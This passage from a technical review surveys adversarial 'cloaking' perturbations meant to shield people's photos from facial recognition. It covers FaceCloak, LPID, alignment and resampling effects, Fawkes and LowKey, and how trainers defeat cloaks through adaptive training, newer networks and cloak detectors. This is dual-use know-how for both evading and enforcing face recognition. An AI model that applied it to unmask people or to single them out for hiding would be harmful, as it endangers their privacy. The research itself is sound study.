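A personal mask added 25 points for ordinary people, which suggests that much of the effect depends on the individual. For celebrities it added only one point. The comparison is uneven because the shared mask could learn from thousands of photos, while each personal mask could learn from ten at most.

FaceCloak depends on the layout more explicitly than any other method here. It finds the eyes, nose and mouth in the one photo Ruth supplies and allows stronger noise in boxes around them, which raised protection of ordinary people from 76.6% to 85.8%. The boxes are fixed in the mask, so they cover her eyes in the next photo only if her eyes are in the same place. Yahn and colleagues did not test the mask on shifted faces, or put boxes of the same size on her cheeks and forehead to check whether the gain comes from the noise's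 position or only its strength.

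## What cropping, alignment and resizing do to a perturbation

Most of the training experiments so far rest on the assumption that a perturbation reaches the network exactly as the protector's software computed it. In practice, the trainer's extraction pipeline changes the perturbation first, which can weaken it in two ways. Cropping discards the part outside the face, which is a spatial loss. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and so removes fine detail. This is called a spectral loss because it removes high spatial frequencies, the noise that changes a lot from one pixel to the next.

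### Losing area and losing detail

Cropping removes more of the perturbation when the face fills less of the photo. In a 224×224 photo, a square face box 200 pixels wide covers 80% of the area, and one 50 pixels wide covers 5%. The perturbation budget limits each pixel separately, so adding noise to the background doesn't reduce the noise allowed on the face. But a surrogate that trains on the whole photo can learn the shortcut from the background, and the noise on the face may then be too weak to work alone.

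As an example of the spectral loss, suppose the software halves a crop from 224 to 112 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Each new pixel in a row falls midway between two old ones and takes their average, or the average of a square of four in two dimensions. The table shows the effect on three repeating noise patterns, in brightness levels. In the last column, the sampling positions are shifted by one old pixel, which is half a new pixel.

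| Noise in the photo | After halving | After halving, positions moved |
|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +8, +8, −8, −8, +8, +8, −8, −8 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +8, +8, +8, +8, −8, −8, −8, −8 | +8, +8, −8, −8 | +8, 0, −8, 0 |

Noise that alternates at every pixel always disappears. Noise that alternates every two pixels keeps its full strength if the sampling positions line up with the pairs and disappears if they straddle them. Noise that alternates every four pixels survives in both cases, so a protector who does not know the exact sampling positions is safer with smooth noise.

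### How LPID models the crop

Oh and colleagues designed LPID, short for Localized, Pipeline-coupled Identity Defense, to avoid both losses. It changes the min-min objective of error-minimising noise in two places:

min_θ Σᵢ min_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_θ( T(xᵢ + mᵢ ⊙ δᵢ) ), yᵢ )

The mask mᵢ is 1 inside the face box and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the noise stays on the face. T crops the box and resizes it to 224×224, which means that the surrogate trains on the extracted face and not on the photo. If the box is s₀ pixels wide, pixel o of the crop reads the box at position

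u(o) = (o + ½)·s₀/224 − ½

and blends the nearest pixels there. Every crop pixel is a fixed weighted sum of photo pixels, so the software can calculate how a change to any photo pixel affects the surrogate's loss.

The software alternates between updating the noise and training the surrogate, as it would for ordinary error-minimising noise, but it applies T to every photo first. It trains the surrogate for one step after every 20 noise updates and makes 60 passes through the photos.

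When T enlarges a small face, each photo pixel affects a patch of crop pixels, and neighbouring photo pixels affect overlapping patches. They therefore tend to move in the same direction, which makes the noise smooth. Oh and colleagues measured this with the share of the noise's energy (its squared values, added up) that lies below a cutoff frequency:

ρ = ‖P δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

where P removes everything above the cutoff. The share was 0.33 for noise computed without T and 0.93 for noise computed through it.

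The cutoff is based on the size of the face in the photo, so the argument that the noise survives applies only if the trainer keeps the face at that size or enlarges it. Shrinking a 200-pixel face to 112 pixels lowers the highest frequency the crop can hold by 44%, which also removes some of the noise below the cutoff.

### What survived in the training test

To test LPID, Oh and colleagues pasted faces from CASIA-WebFace onto photos of unrelated places. The faces were 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 pixels wide and placed at random in a 224×224 frame. The trainer cropped each face, resized it and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to identify 25 people. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the accuracy when the images are compressed as JPEGs at quality 85 before the crop, as a website might do on upload.

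| Noise | Resized to 224 | Resized to 112 | JPEG, then 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| Error-minimising, whole photo | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Error-minimising, face only | 24.4 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| REM, face only | 36.9 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Segue, guessed labels | 72.1 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| LPID | 4.9 | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| Guessing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Error-minimising noise computed for the whole photo gave almost no protection after the crop. Restricting it to the face made it much more effective, even with the same limit per pixel. LPID brought accuracy close to guessing at both sizes. Its noise was computed on a ResNet-18 but worked about as well against three other types of network, whose accuracy was between 4.4% and 9.1%.

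Pixel averaging cannot fully explain why the older methods failed. When faces are resized to 112 pixels, only those 150 or 200 pixels wide shrink, and the other three sizes grow. Yet REM, when restricted to the face, protected strongly at 224 pixels and not at all at 112. The change in sampling positions may matter as well as the loss of detail.

JPEG compression tripled the accuracy against LPID, to 20.8%. Smooth noise should resist compression better than fine noise, but a 50-pixel face is only about six JPEG blocks wide, so even a pattern that is broad relative to the face can be fine detail within a block. Oh and colleagues acknowledge LPID's weakness to JPEG.

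Oh and colleagues also tested the mask and the modelled resize, T, separately on 50 people at 112 pixels. With neither, accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 71.1% for clean photos. The mask alone reduced it to 25.4%, and T alone reduced it to 2.3%. Adding the mask to T made no difference because, with T, noise outside the crop cannot change the surrogate's loss, so the optimisation never creates any. The mask alone achieved about two-thirds of T's reduction, although Oh and colleagues call T the decisive factor. Apart from any effect on frequency, T may also help because the surrogate receives every face at the same size and position, as the trainer's network will.

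Another test used 25 people's faces at 224 pixels, without pasting, and the trainer shrank them to 112. Accuracy was 6.3% with LPID and 35.7% with error-minimising noise. The modelled resize does not easily explain this result. If the face box covered the whole image, T would resize 224 pixels to 224, so LPID's objective would be the same as the ordinary one.

### Segue without its labels

Segue's generator needs a code for the person in each photo, and Oh and colleagues guessed these codes in the main test. Two photos of the same person can then get different codes, and photos of different people can get the same code, so the noise is no longer specific to one person. Accuracy stayed at 72.1%.

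With the true labels, accuracy fell to 21.2% in the test without pasted faces. Segue therefore did better than error-minimising noise after the halving, although its distortion layer did not model cropping or resizing.

The guessed labels make the main comparison unfair to Segue. Ruth knows which photos show her, and LPID uses the same knowledge, since its loss needs a label yᵢ that groups each person's photos. Segue's real difficulty, as already described, is that separate users have to agree on different codes.

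LPID has a similar problem. A classifier with only one name to choose from is never wrong, so the loss would provide no signal if the software had only Ruth's album. The software would have to add other people's photos. Oh and colleagues tested albums of 25 and 50 people.

Other features of the test also favour the protector. The trainer starts from random weights and only has to identify people from a short list. The trainer crops the same square that the protector's software used, and T does not include landmark alignment.

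### What real alignment does at matching time

The best measurements of real landmark alignment come from matching at test time with a fixed recognizer, not from training.

Parlayıcı and colleagues first checked how the designers of thirteen protective perturbation methods from 2021 to 2026 tested their own work, reading the released code wherever it existed. Seven methods pass the whole image to the recognizer, though one of these uses photos that were already aligned. Four crop the image to the detector's box, and one does not document its procedure. Only TIP-IM detects the face and aligns it to a template. In the code for CLIP2Protect, the make-up tool mentioned earlier, the recognizer scores a cropped face, but the program saves the uncropped picture as the protected photo.

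The team then measured how alignment affects finished files. Their main example is MI-FGSM, a standard attack that moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the similarity score and carries some momentum from one step to the next. It changed 1,000 FFHQ portraits by up to 16/255 per pixel. Each of four recognizers served in turn as the target, with the other three as surrogates. A photo counted as protected if its similarity to the clean version fell below a threshold with a 1% false match rate.

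The perturbation protected 54.8% of the photos when the recognizer received the whole photo, shrunk to its input size, and 24.4% when the software aligned and cropped the same files. For the team's earlier attack, which allows larger changes on the face than elsewhere, the protection rate fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the parts of the pipeline one at a time on 300 photos to find the cause. The table shows how much each part raised or lowered protection, in percentage points.

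| Part added | MI-FGSM | Attack concentrated on the face |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling at the template's scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmark shift | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

The crop matters little here because it covers about 61% of an FFHQ portrait, a far larger share than the small faces take up in the LPID test images. The last part helps the protector because the noise moves the detected landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, so the software aligns the face slightly wrongly and the recognizer does worse. The table is better evidence for the ranking of the parts than for their exact sizes, because the team recalibrated the threshold after every change and making the changes in another order could give different values.

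Resampling causes most of the loss because the software samples the noise at different positions from those used in the optimisation, as in the second row of the table of patterns. Extra loss of detail is not the cause, since an FFHQ face is 1.28 times as large in the aligned crop as in the shrunken whole photo and so keeps finer detail.

### The half-pixel test

Parlayıcı and colleagues checked this by changing only the sampling positions. They shrank 200 whole photos from 256 to 112 pixels as before, but moved the positions by half an output pixel, or 1.14 photo pixels. On IR152, one of the four recognizers, MI-FGSM's protection fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. Even a quarter-pixel shift reduced it to 28.0%. The attack that was concentrated on the face lost at most 3.5 points on any recognizer.

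FaceNet was the exception among the four, with a drop from 47.5% to 36.5%. It takes 160-pixel images, while the surrogates take 112-pixel ones, so noise that worked on FaceNet had already worked despite a change in sampling positions. These results weaken some of the evidence that perturbations transfer between recognizers. If the surrogate and target shrink the photo in exactly the same way, noise can succeed on the target because they share sampling positions, and fail when those positions change.

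The attack concentrated on the face loses protection for a different reason, a change of scale. It protected 95.3% of photos on IR152 when the face was the size used in the optimisation, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times that size, and 52.3% at 1.47 times.

A further experiment varied the noise's location and smoothness separately. The software either spread the budget evenly or concentrated it around the landmarks. It computed the noise either at the full 256×256 pixels or at 64×64, then enlarged the smaller version to make it smooth. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of 300 photos protected, and the last gives the percentage points lost when the whole photo is shifted by half a pixel.

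| Noise | Whole photo | Aligned crop | Lost to half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, spread evenly | 60.1 | 38.4 | 31.2 |
| Fine, concentrated on the face | 92.9 | 86.0 | 16.6 |
| Smooth, spread evenly | 41.3 | 31.5 | 0.4 |
| Smooth, concentrated on the face | 91.8 | 87.6 | 0.2 |

Making the noise smooth almost removed its dependence on sampling positions, but smooth noise spread evenly still protected fewer aligned faces than fine noise did. Concentrating the noise on the face helped much more, partly because the concentrated noise could reach 32/255 on some pixels, even though the average change was the same in every row. LPID also combines noise on the face with smooth noise, but kept its limit at 8/255 everywhere.

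### How sensitive the measured losses are

The fall from 54.8% to 24.4% is a loss of 56%, but that share depends on the experiment. One surrogate had received photos with the wrong brightness scaling, and with correct scaling the loss was 36%. It also varies with the strength of the noise. In a series of runs on 300 photos, alignment cost 2.7 points at a budget of 8/255, 22.2 points at 16/255 and 5.2 points at 32/255. At 8/255 there was hardly any protection to lose, and at 32/255 most photos stayed well below the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare the similarity scores directly:

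Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned

Each term is the similarity between the protected photo and its clean version in one of the two pipelines. A negative value means the aligned face is easier to recognise. The average stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 at all budgets, so the effect of alignment varied less than the percentages did.

Comparing a photo with its own clean version is also unrealistic, because a gallery usually holds other photos of the person. In a test on 142 people from CelebA-HQ, with up to nine other photos of each person, alignment still made MI-FGSM 27.5 points less effective. The test did not include a search through a large gallery of strangers.

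The threshold causes a separate error. Ten of the thirteen methods reuse the same four thresholds, one for each recognizer, which should give a false match rate of 1%. The actual rate was between 0.8% and 2.0% on aligned FFHQ crops and between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photos. Whole photos of different people resemble one another more, probably because they share backgrounds and framing, so they need a higher threshold. For the recognizer MobileFace, the reused threshold is 0.302, while Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated 0.288 for aligned crops and 0.402 for whole photos.

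A threshold that is too low understates how well a perturbation hides a person and overstates how well it impersonates someone. Correcting the threshold reduced the measured success of AMT-GAN, which impersonates people using generated make-up, from 30.2% to 14.1% on whole photos. Alignment then made no clear difference to AMT-GAN's success, so the evidence that alignment weakens perturbations applies only to hiding a person.

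### When the detector changes

A protector may also not know which detector the operator uses. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) used seven detectors and 3,000 CelebA-HQ photos of 300 people. The altered photos formed the gallery, and clean photos were searched against it. A fixed ArcFace network both computed the noise and did the matching, so only the preprocessing differed.

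Croft and colleagues found that almost every altered photo escaped a match when the noise was computed for the same face detector the operator used. When the detectors differed, the result depended on how similarly they cropped. Noise that LowKey computed for the detector CenterFace worked on 100% of photos when the operator also used CenterFace, but on 22% when the operator used OpenCV's detector. Noise computed for MTCNN still worked on 99% when the operator used RetinaFace, which draws similar boxes around faces. The tests did not include landmark alignment.

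The noise itself can also change the crop. When the software reran MTCNN on photos with LowKey's noise, the new box overlapped the old one by 94%. That small difference raised the average similarity between an altered photo and its clean original from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the detector and recognizer were both the expected ones.

The interpolation method mattered much less than the detector, with one exception. When MI-FGSM computed the noise with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies single pixels instead of blending them, the similarity stayed at 0.87 or higher.

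Alignment should reduce the differences between detectors. Parlayıcı and colleagues found this for MTCNN and RetinaFace. After alignment, MI-FGSM protected 24.4% of its photos with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace. But these two detectors already agree closely in tests by Croft and colleagues, so they are an easy test of this.

### Putting alignment into the optimisation

If the noise fails because the optimisation sampled the photo at the wrong positions, the remedy is to sample it at the right ones. Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced the surrogate's embedding f(resize(x + δ)) with f(A_ℓ(x + δ)), where A_ℓ aligns and crops the photo using landmarks ℓ. The software calculates how each photo pixel affects the aligned crop, so it can adjust the pixels in the uploaded photo.

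This calculation does not include the detector. To allow for errors in the landmarks, the software moves them at random by about 1.5 pixels at each step. It also chooses the aligned crop or the whole photo with equal probability, because the operator might use either.

With this change, MI-FGSM protected 74.6% of the aligned faces instead of 24.4%. Protection on whole photos also rose, from 54.8% to 68.2%. When RetinaFace supplied the landmarks for matching, the figure was 73.0%.

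Random scaling can achieve part of this without knowledge of the template. For the attack concentrated on the face, random scaling raised protection after alignment by 6.2 points, and using the actual alignment raised it by another 6.1.

The improvement was smaller on newer recognizers. On three that no attack had used as a surrogate, ordinary MI-FGSM protected an average of 1.9% of aligned faces, and the version with alignment protected 47.3%. On the commercial service Face++, protection rose from 13.1% to 56.6% in a test of 99 photos. Modelling the pipeline removes one cause of failure, but the noise still has to work on an unknown network.

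TIP-IM had included alignment years earlier. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, find the face with MTCNN, align it to a 112×112 crop and compute the noise there, so it lies only on the face. The method minimises

D(x_p, x_t) − D(x_p, x_r)

where D is the squared distance between embeddings, x_p the protected photo, x_r the original and x_t a photo of somebody else. At each step the software tries ten such people and keeps the one that brings the largest gain.

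Yang and colleagues used ArcFace to compute noise for photos of 500 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They added it only to the searched photos and left all training data clean. On five other recognizers, the closest gallery photo showed someone else in 70% to 85% of searches.

If noise depends on the sampling positions used in its optimisation, TIP-IM should do better on aligned crops than on whole photos. Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted this before running the test, and found that TIP-IM protected 42.9% of aligned faces but only 17.8% of whole photos. The usual test had therefore made TIP-IM, the only method that aligns faces, look much weaker than it is. Their settings differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

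### What a standard template means for each side

Aligning faces to a standard template helps the model trainer against any perturbation computed without that template. Trainers align faces to improve recognition, but the same step also weakened MI-FGSM's noise, even though the trainer made no attempt to detect it. However, the template is public, so a protector can compute noise for it in advance.

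A trainer can weaken the noise only slightly by making small changes to the crop template, and somewhat more by dropping alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this on the three newer recognizers with noise optimised for the 112-pixel template. The noise kept 87% to 101% of the improvement on crops of 128 or 160 pixels and on an 11% wider crop, and 72% to 78% when the software cropped the detector's box without alignment.

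Optimising noise only for aligned crops is also risky. On one of the newer recognizers, this noise protected 75.3% of aligned faces and 51.7% of whole photos, while noise optimised for both protected 60.3% and 70.7%, respectively.

These results all concern fixed recognizers. A protector adding noise to training data could replace LPID's square crop with landmark alignment. The calculation would be no harder in principle, because with fixed landmarks each aligned pixel is also a weighted sum of photo pixels. A convincing test would let the trainer choose the detector and the alignment template after the protector adds the noise, and would start training from a network pretrained on faces.

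## Cloaks that misplace a person's identity, and how trainers defeat them

A cloak that survives cropping and alignment still has to work on a recognizer the protector has never seen and that may not exist yet. Fawkes and LowKey alter the photos a model trainer stores or trains on, while new photos of the person are left unaltered. Their designers reported almost complete protection, but other researchers found much weaker protection when they used different recognizers or assumed the trainer knew about the programs.

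### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted a recognizer trained on Ruth's cloaked photos to link her name to features that her real face lacks. Write Φ for the surrogate's embedding, x for a photo, δ for the cloak, |δ| for its visible size and ρ for the limit on that size. The ideal cloak moves the embedding as far as possible from the true one:

max_δ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖, subject to |δ| < ρ

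To make the search faster, the program picks another person as a landmark and moves Ruth's embedding towards theirs.

1. Take K random people from a public dataset and compute the average embedding C_k of each person's photos.
2. For each candidate, measure the distance from C_k to the closest of Ruth's photos. The target T is the candidate for whom this distance is largest: T = argmax_k min_x ‖Φ(x) − C_k‖.
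3. Pair each of Ruth's photos with a random photo x_T of the target, and find the cloak that minimises

‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖ + λ·max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

Suppose Ruth has two photos. Candidate A's average is 0.7 from one and 1.6 from the other, and candidate B's is 1.1 and 1.2 away. Fawkes chooses B because B's smaller distance, 1.1, is greater than A's, 0.7.

The program measures visible size with DSSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The limit ρ is 0.007. The second term of the formula is zero below this limit and grows as DSSIM rises above it. Unlike the perturbation budget ε, ρ does not cap the change to any single pixel.

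A classifier trained on the cloaked photos should learn to associate Ruth's name with embeddings near the target's. A clean photo of Ruth is far from those embeddings, so the classifier labels it as someone closer. The target does not have to be in the trainer's dataset, but someone in it has to be closer to Ruth's real face than her cloaked photos are. The classifier misidentified 68% of clean photos with two people in the dataset, and over 99% with more than six.

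In most of their tests, Shan and colleagues added a final layer to a pretrained network and trained that layer on PubFig (65 people) or FaceScrub. When they computed the cloaks on the same network the trainer used, the classifier misidentified every clean photo of the protected person. Cloaks moved the embedding much less when the trainer used a different network. Computing them on a surrogate network that had undergone adversarial training solved this, and protection was then at least 95% for every pair of networks. Protection was 100% against a recognizer trained from scratch on CASIA-WebFace.

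The team also tested three commercial services with 82 photos of one co-author. They uploaded 50 as the known photos and searched with the other 32, all clean. The table shows the percentage of searches in which each service failed to identify the co-author.

| Service | No cloak | Cloak from ordinary surrogate | Cloak from adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0 | 100 | 100 |
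| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Thirty-two photos of one face are a small sample. Even with no failures in 32 searches, the true failure rate for that person could be as high as 9%, and other people's faces might be harder to hide.

Shan and colleagues also reported that protection fell to 64% when the trainer's network had undergone much more adversarial training than the surrogate. Raising the visibility limit above 0.01 restored protection to 100%.

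### LowKey

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected that high-performance systems search a gallery instead of training on each person's photos. Their method therefore aims only to corrupt the gallery entry. It pushes the altered photo's embedding away from the original's, without using a landmark person.

Write x′ for the altered photo and Dᵢ(a, b) for the squared distance, up to scaling, between the embeddings that surrogate i computes for a and b. LowKey looks for the x′ that maximises

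(1/2n)·Σᵢ [ Dᵢ(A(x), A(x′)) + Dᵢ(A(x), A(G(x′))) ] − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

A stands for detecting the face, aligning it and resizing it to 112×112 pixels. Parlayıcı and colleagues later included this step in the optimisation as a remedy for MI-FGSM.

G is a Gaussian blur. The noise has to work both with and without it, which favours smooth patterns. Cherepanova and colleagues tested the noise on recognizers that blur every photo before computing its embedding. These recognizers identified the protected person correctly in 13% to 23% of searches when the team left G out of the optimisation, and in at most 1% when they included it.

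The four surrogates are 152-layer networks of two types, each type trained once with ArcFace and once with CosFace, both margin-based losses. When the noise was computed on only one surrogate, 46.2% of searches on a 50-layer network of the other type still returned the right person among the 50 closest photos. Computing the noise on all four reduced this to 4.2%, although the 50-layer network was not among them.

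The last term penalises visible change as measured by LPIPS, with a weight α of 0.05. It sets no hard limit, so some photos change more than others. Fainter noise was much less effective. Raising α to 0.08 meant that Amazon Rekognition listed the right person among its 50 closest matches in 17.2% of searches, up from 2.4% at 0.05.

The main commercial test used FaceScrub, with 100 of its 530 celebrities protected. The gallery for Amazon also contained the dataset's roughly one million photos of strangers, while the gallery for Microsoft held only the celebrities. The table gives the percentage of searches with clean photos that found the right person.

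| Protection | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Fawkes therefore gave complete protection in its designers' test but very little in this one. The conditions were very different, since Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 photos of a single person.

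LowKey protected full-size photos less well. In a test with ten people, each with about 17 photos in the gallery, Amazon listed the right person among the 50 closest matches in 32.5% of searches when the photos had the strongest noise. With a fifth as many optimisation steps, which makes the noise less visible, it did so in 94.5% of searches, close to the 98.5% for clean photos. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the weaker protection on full-size photos to the services' own detection, alignment and rescaling, which affect large photos more. Protection was stronger when people had fewer photos in the gallery. With five each, Amazon's rate under the strongest noise fell to 11%.

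Fawkes and LowKey both leave visible changes in photos. Cherepanova and colleagues describe marks like moustaches and lines on the nose in photos altered by Fawkes, and changed textures and spots on the skin in photos altered by LowKey.

### One uncloaked photo in the gallery

In the earlier example with Ruth, Omar and Lena, one clean photo stored beside the altered one brought Ruth's score back to 0.96. With several photos, the result also depends on how the system combines them. Suppose Ruth's gallery holds four cloaked photos with the embedding (0, 0.28, 0.96), and may also hold clean ones with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A camera takes a new photo with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). Omar scores 0.48 against it in every case.

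The table compares two matching rules. One, nearest-neighbour search, uses the best score of any single stored photo. The other first averages all photos of each person.

| Ruth's stored photos | Ruth's best single score | Score of Ruth's average | Nearest neighbour returns | Averaging returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cloaked | 0.22 | 0.22 | Omar | Omar |
| Four cloaked, one clean | 0.96 | 0.43 | Ruth | Omar |
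| Four cloaked, two clean | 0.96 | 0.59 | Ruth | Ruth |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, even if the clean photo were an old portrait that scored only 0.5, it would still outscore Omar. Adding more cloaked photos, as Shan and colleagues suggest, can help against averaging, but it has no effect on a nearest-neighbour search, because even 100 cloaked photos would leave the clean photo's score at 0.96.

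When Shan and colleagues tested a trained classifier, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the person's photos were clean. They proposed adding a Sybil account, which is a second account under another name. It holds photos of someone else that Fawkes alters until their embeddings lie close to the person's real ones. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the person's own photos were clean. A Sybil account could also work against a nearest-neighbour search. A Sybil photo at (0.65, 0.76, 0) would score 0.998 against the new photo and outrank Ruth's clean one, but an investigator who asks for a list of candidates would still find Ruth in second place.

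Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour search and found that one uncloaked photo was enough to defeat current cloaks. Many people already have uncloaked photos online. A trainer can gather these without having to detect cloaks, by collecting only photos posted before the first cloaking programs appeared.

### Why the trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest between protector and trainer as a game and argue that earlier studies analysed the wrong game. In the static game, the protector alters a set of photos, the trainer builds a recognizer from them, and someone tests the recognizer on an unaltered photo. The protector wins if the recognizer misidentifies the person and the altered photos still look like the originals. A protector can therefore win with a cloaking program that defeats the best recognizer available when the program was made.

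In the dynamic game, the two sides repeat these moves in rounds. Each round, the protector posts new photos, possibly cloaked with a new program, and the trainer adds them to the photos already collected. Both sides can change their methods, but the protector can't change a photo the trainer has already copied.

Suppose Ruth cloaks the photos she posts in 2020 with one program and those she posts in 2022 with a better one. In 2023, the trainer finds a network that resists the first program. The trainer can then build Ruth's gallery entry from the 2020 photos alone. The better cloaks don't protect her, because her face has changed so little that the old photos still identify her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a recognizer trained on photos of a person at 20 can still recognize them at 30.

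"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" concludes that there can be no arms race, because a cloaked photo has to defeat every new recognizer for as long as the person still resembles it. The argument is strongest for people whose cloaked photos have already been collected. It depends on whether the trainer can eventually get a network that resists the old cloak, which has to be tested experimentally.

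### Switching to another network

The experiments used nearest-neighbour search with a fixed network on FaceScrub. Each of 20 people in turn took the role of protector and altered all of their stored photos, which made up 70% of their images. The other 30% stayed unaltered for testing.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, the original 0.3 and the updated 1.0. The next table combines their averages over the 20 people with single-celebrity rates from *FaceCure*, the code repository that the user ftramer published for the experiments. The rates measure errors on the protected person's clean photos, so a higher rate means stronger protection. Results without an exact average are described in words.

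| Trainer's network | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace, a surrogate for Fawkes 0.3 | 55–77% across the three programs | 55–77% | 55–77% |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | little effect | effective | effective |
| Celeb1M, a surrogate for Fawkes 1.0 | little effect | 100% | effective |
| MagFace | little effect | ineffective (0% for one person) | effective (100% for one person) |
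| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | little effect | ineffective | 16% |

Although people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, version 0.3 had a substantial effect only on the WebFace network, where the error rate for unprotected people was 8%. Switching to version 1.0 did not fix this. When half of a person's photos carried the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate on Celeb1M was 6%.

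CLIP is a general image network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned it on CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2 with captions such as "A photograph of user #12". This raised its accuracy on clean FaceScrub photos from 83% to over 95%, but it lost most of its resistance to cloaks. They then mixed the weights of the two versions:

θ = 0.6·θ_tuned + 0.4·θ_CLIP

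The mixture's error rate was normally 8% but rose to 16% on photos of people protected by LowKey, so LowKey still had a small effect.

A trainer can avoid losing accuracy by searching with MagFace first and running the more resistant network only when the best match scores poorly. This works because Fawkes and LowKey usually move a photo's embedding far from everyone's, so a search for Ruth finds no close match. With a threshold that sent fewer than 2% of clean photos to the second network, the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the resistance to cloaks.

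These results are weaker evidence than they seem that trainers can defeat cloaks by waiting for newer networks. MagFace appeared in March 2021, eight months after the first Fawkes release but a month before version 1.0. CLIP and LowKey both date from January 2021. The face experiments show that cloaks can fail on networks their designers did not use as surrogates, whether the cloak or the network came first.

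In an ImageNet experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed noise of up to 16/255 using four networks available in 2015, then tested it on later networks. A network from December 2015 had the right answer among its top five for 36% of the altered images, and one from October 2020 did for 86%. The improvement was uneven, and one network from 2019 reached only 61%. The experiment supports the general claim about transfer, but it used altered test images of ordinary objects and did not involve cloaks or galleries.

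### Training on other people's cloaks

A trainer who doesn't want to wait can use the cloaking program too. Fawkes is open-source software and LowKey is a web service, so anyone can run them on public photos without knowing how they work.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave the trainer photos of 265 of the 530 FaceScrub celebrities. They ran Fawkes 0.3 on the photos of all 265, LowKey on those of 150 and Fawkes 1.0 on those of 50. They then added a temporary final layer with 265 outputs to the WebFace network and fine-tuned the whole network for 500 steps, using both versions of each photo with the same name:

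min_θ Σᵢ [ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + L(f_θ(Attack(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

The second loss is low only if the network labels a cloaked photo with its owner's real name, so the network learns to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions of a photo similar embeddings. This is easier than adversarial training because Ruth's cloak stays fixed as the network changes.

The team then removed the network's final layer and tested it on people outside the 265. All three programs failed, and the error rate was no higher for protected people than for anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper in ICLR Blogposts, gives that rate as 5% to 8%. The cloaks also failed against the same network, without further training, on PubFig's photos of 150 celebrities.

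Adaptive training had the same result whether the trainer used nearest-neighbour search, trained a final layer or fine-tuned a whole classifier. Without it, cloaks misled a separately trained final layer most often, with an error rate of at least 93%, compared with 73% to 77% for the other two methods. This helps explain the high protection that Shan and colleagues reported, because most of their tests trained only a final layer.

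The trainer can also build a detector for cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a small image network on clean and cloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It classified 99.8% of photos correctly for LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.1% for Fawkes at its weakest. A detector trained only on Fawkes reached 99.4% accuracy on LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey missed more than half of the photos cloaked with Fawkes.

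The test set contained equal numbers of clean and cloaked photos, which makes the detector look more precise than it would be on the web. Suppose that one scraped photo in 1,000 is cloaked, and that the detector catches 99.8% of cloaked photos but wrongly flags 0.2% of clean ones. Out of a million photos, it would flag 998 cloaked ones and 1,998 clean ones, so two-thirds of the flagged photos would be clean. These errors would matter little to a trainer, who would only discard some clean photos. They would matter more if the police used the detector to single out people who try to hide, a risk that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise.

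### Does the shared structure of faces help the trainer?

Resistance learned from some people's cloaks carries over to other people's. Both the fine-tuned network and the detector worked on people whose photos they had not trained on. These experiments do not show whether this happens because faces share a structure.

There is some reason to expect this, because all the photos were aligned and Ruth's cloak therefore changed the same parts of the crop as the cloaks of the 265 training celebrities. If a cloaking program tends to disturb the area around the eyes in a similar way for everyone, a network can learn from other people's photos to ignore that disturbance.

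The way the cloaking programs generate noise could explain the result just as well. Each version of a program uses the same surrogates, visibility measure and optimisation for every user, so its noise may have a recognisable texture whatever the photo shows. The detector's transfer from Fawkes to LowKey suggests this, since both programs optimise noise on face recognizers, but it fits either explanation because both also worked on aligned faces.

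A variant of the layout experiment proposed for generators could separate the two. One network would train on aligned cloaked photos, and another on photos randomly shifted and rotated after cloaking. If a shared layout is necessary, the second network should be less resistant to cloaks on photos of new people. Another test could apply the same kind of cloak to objects and measure resistance on unseen classes.

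### Secret randomness
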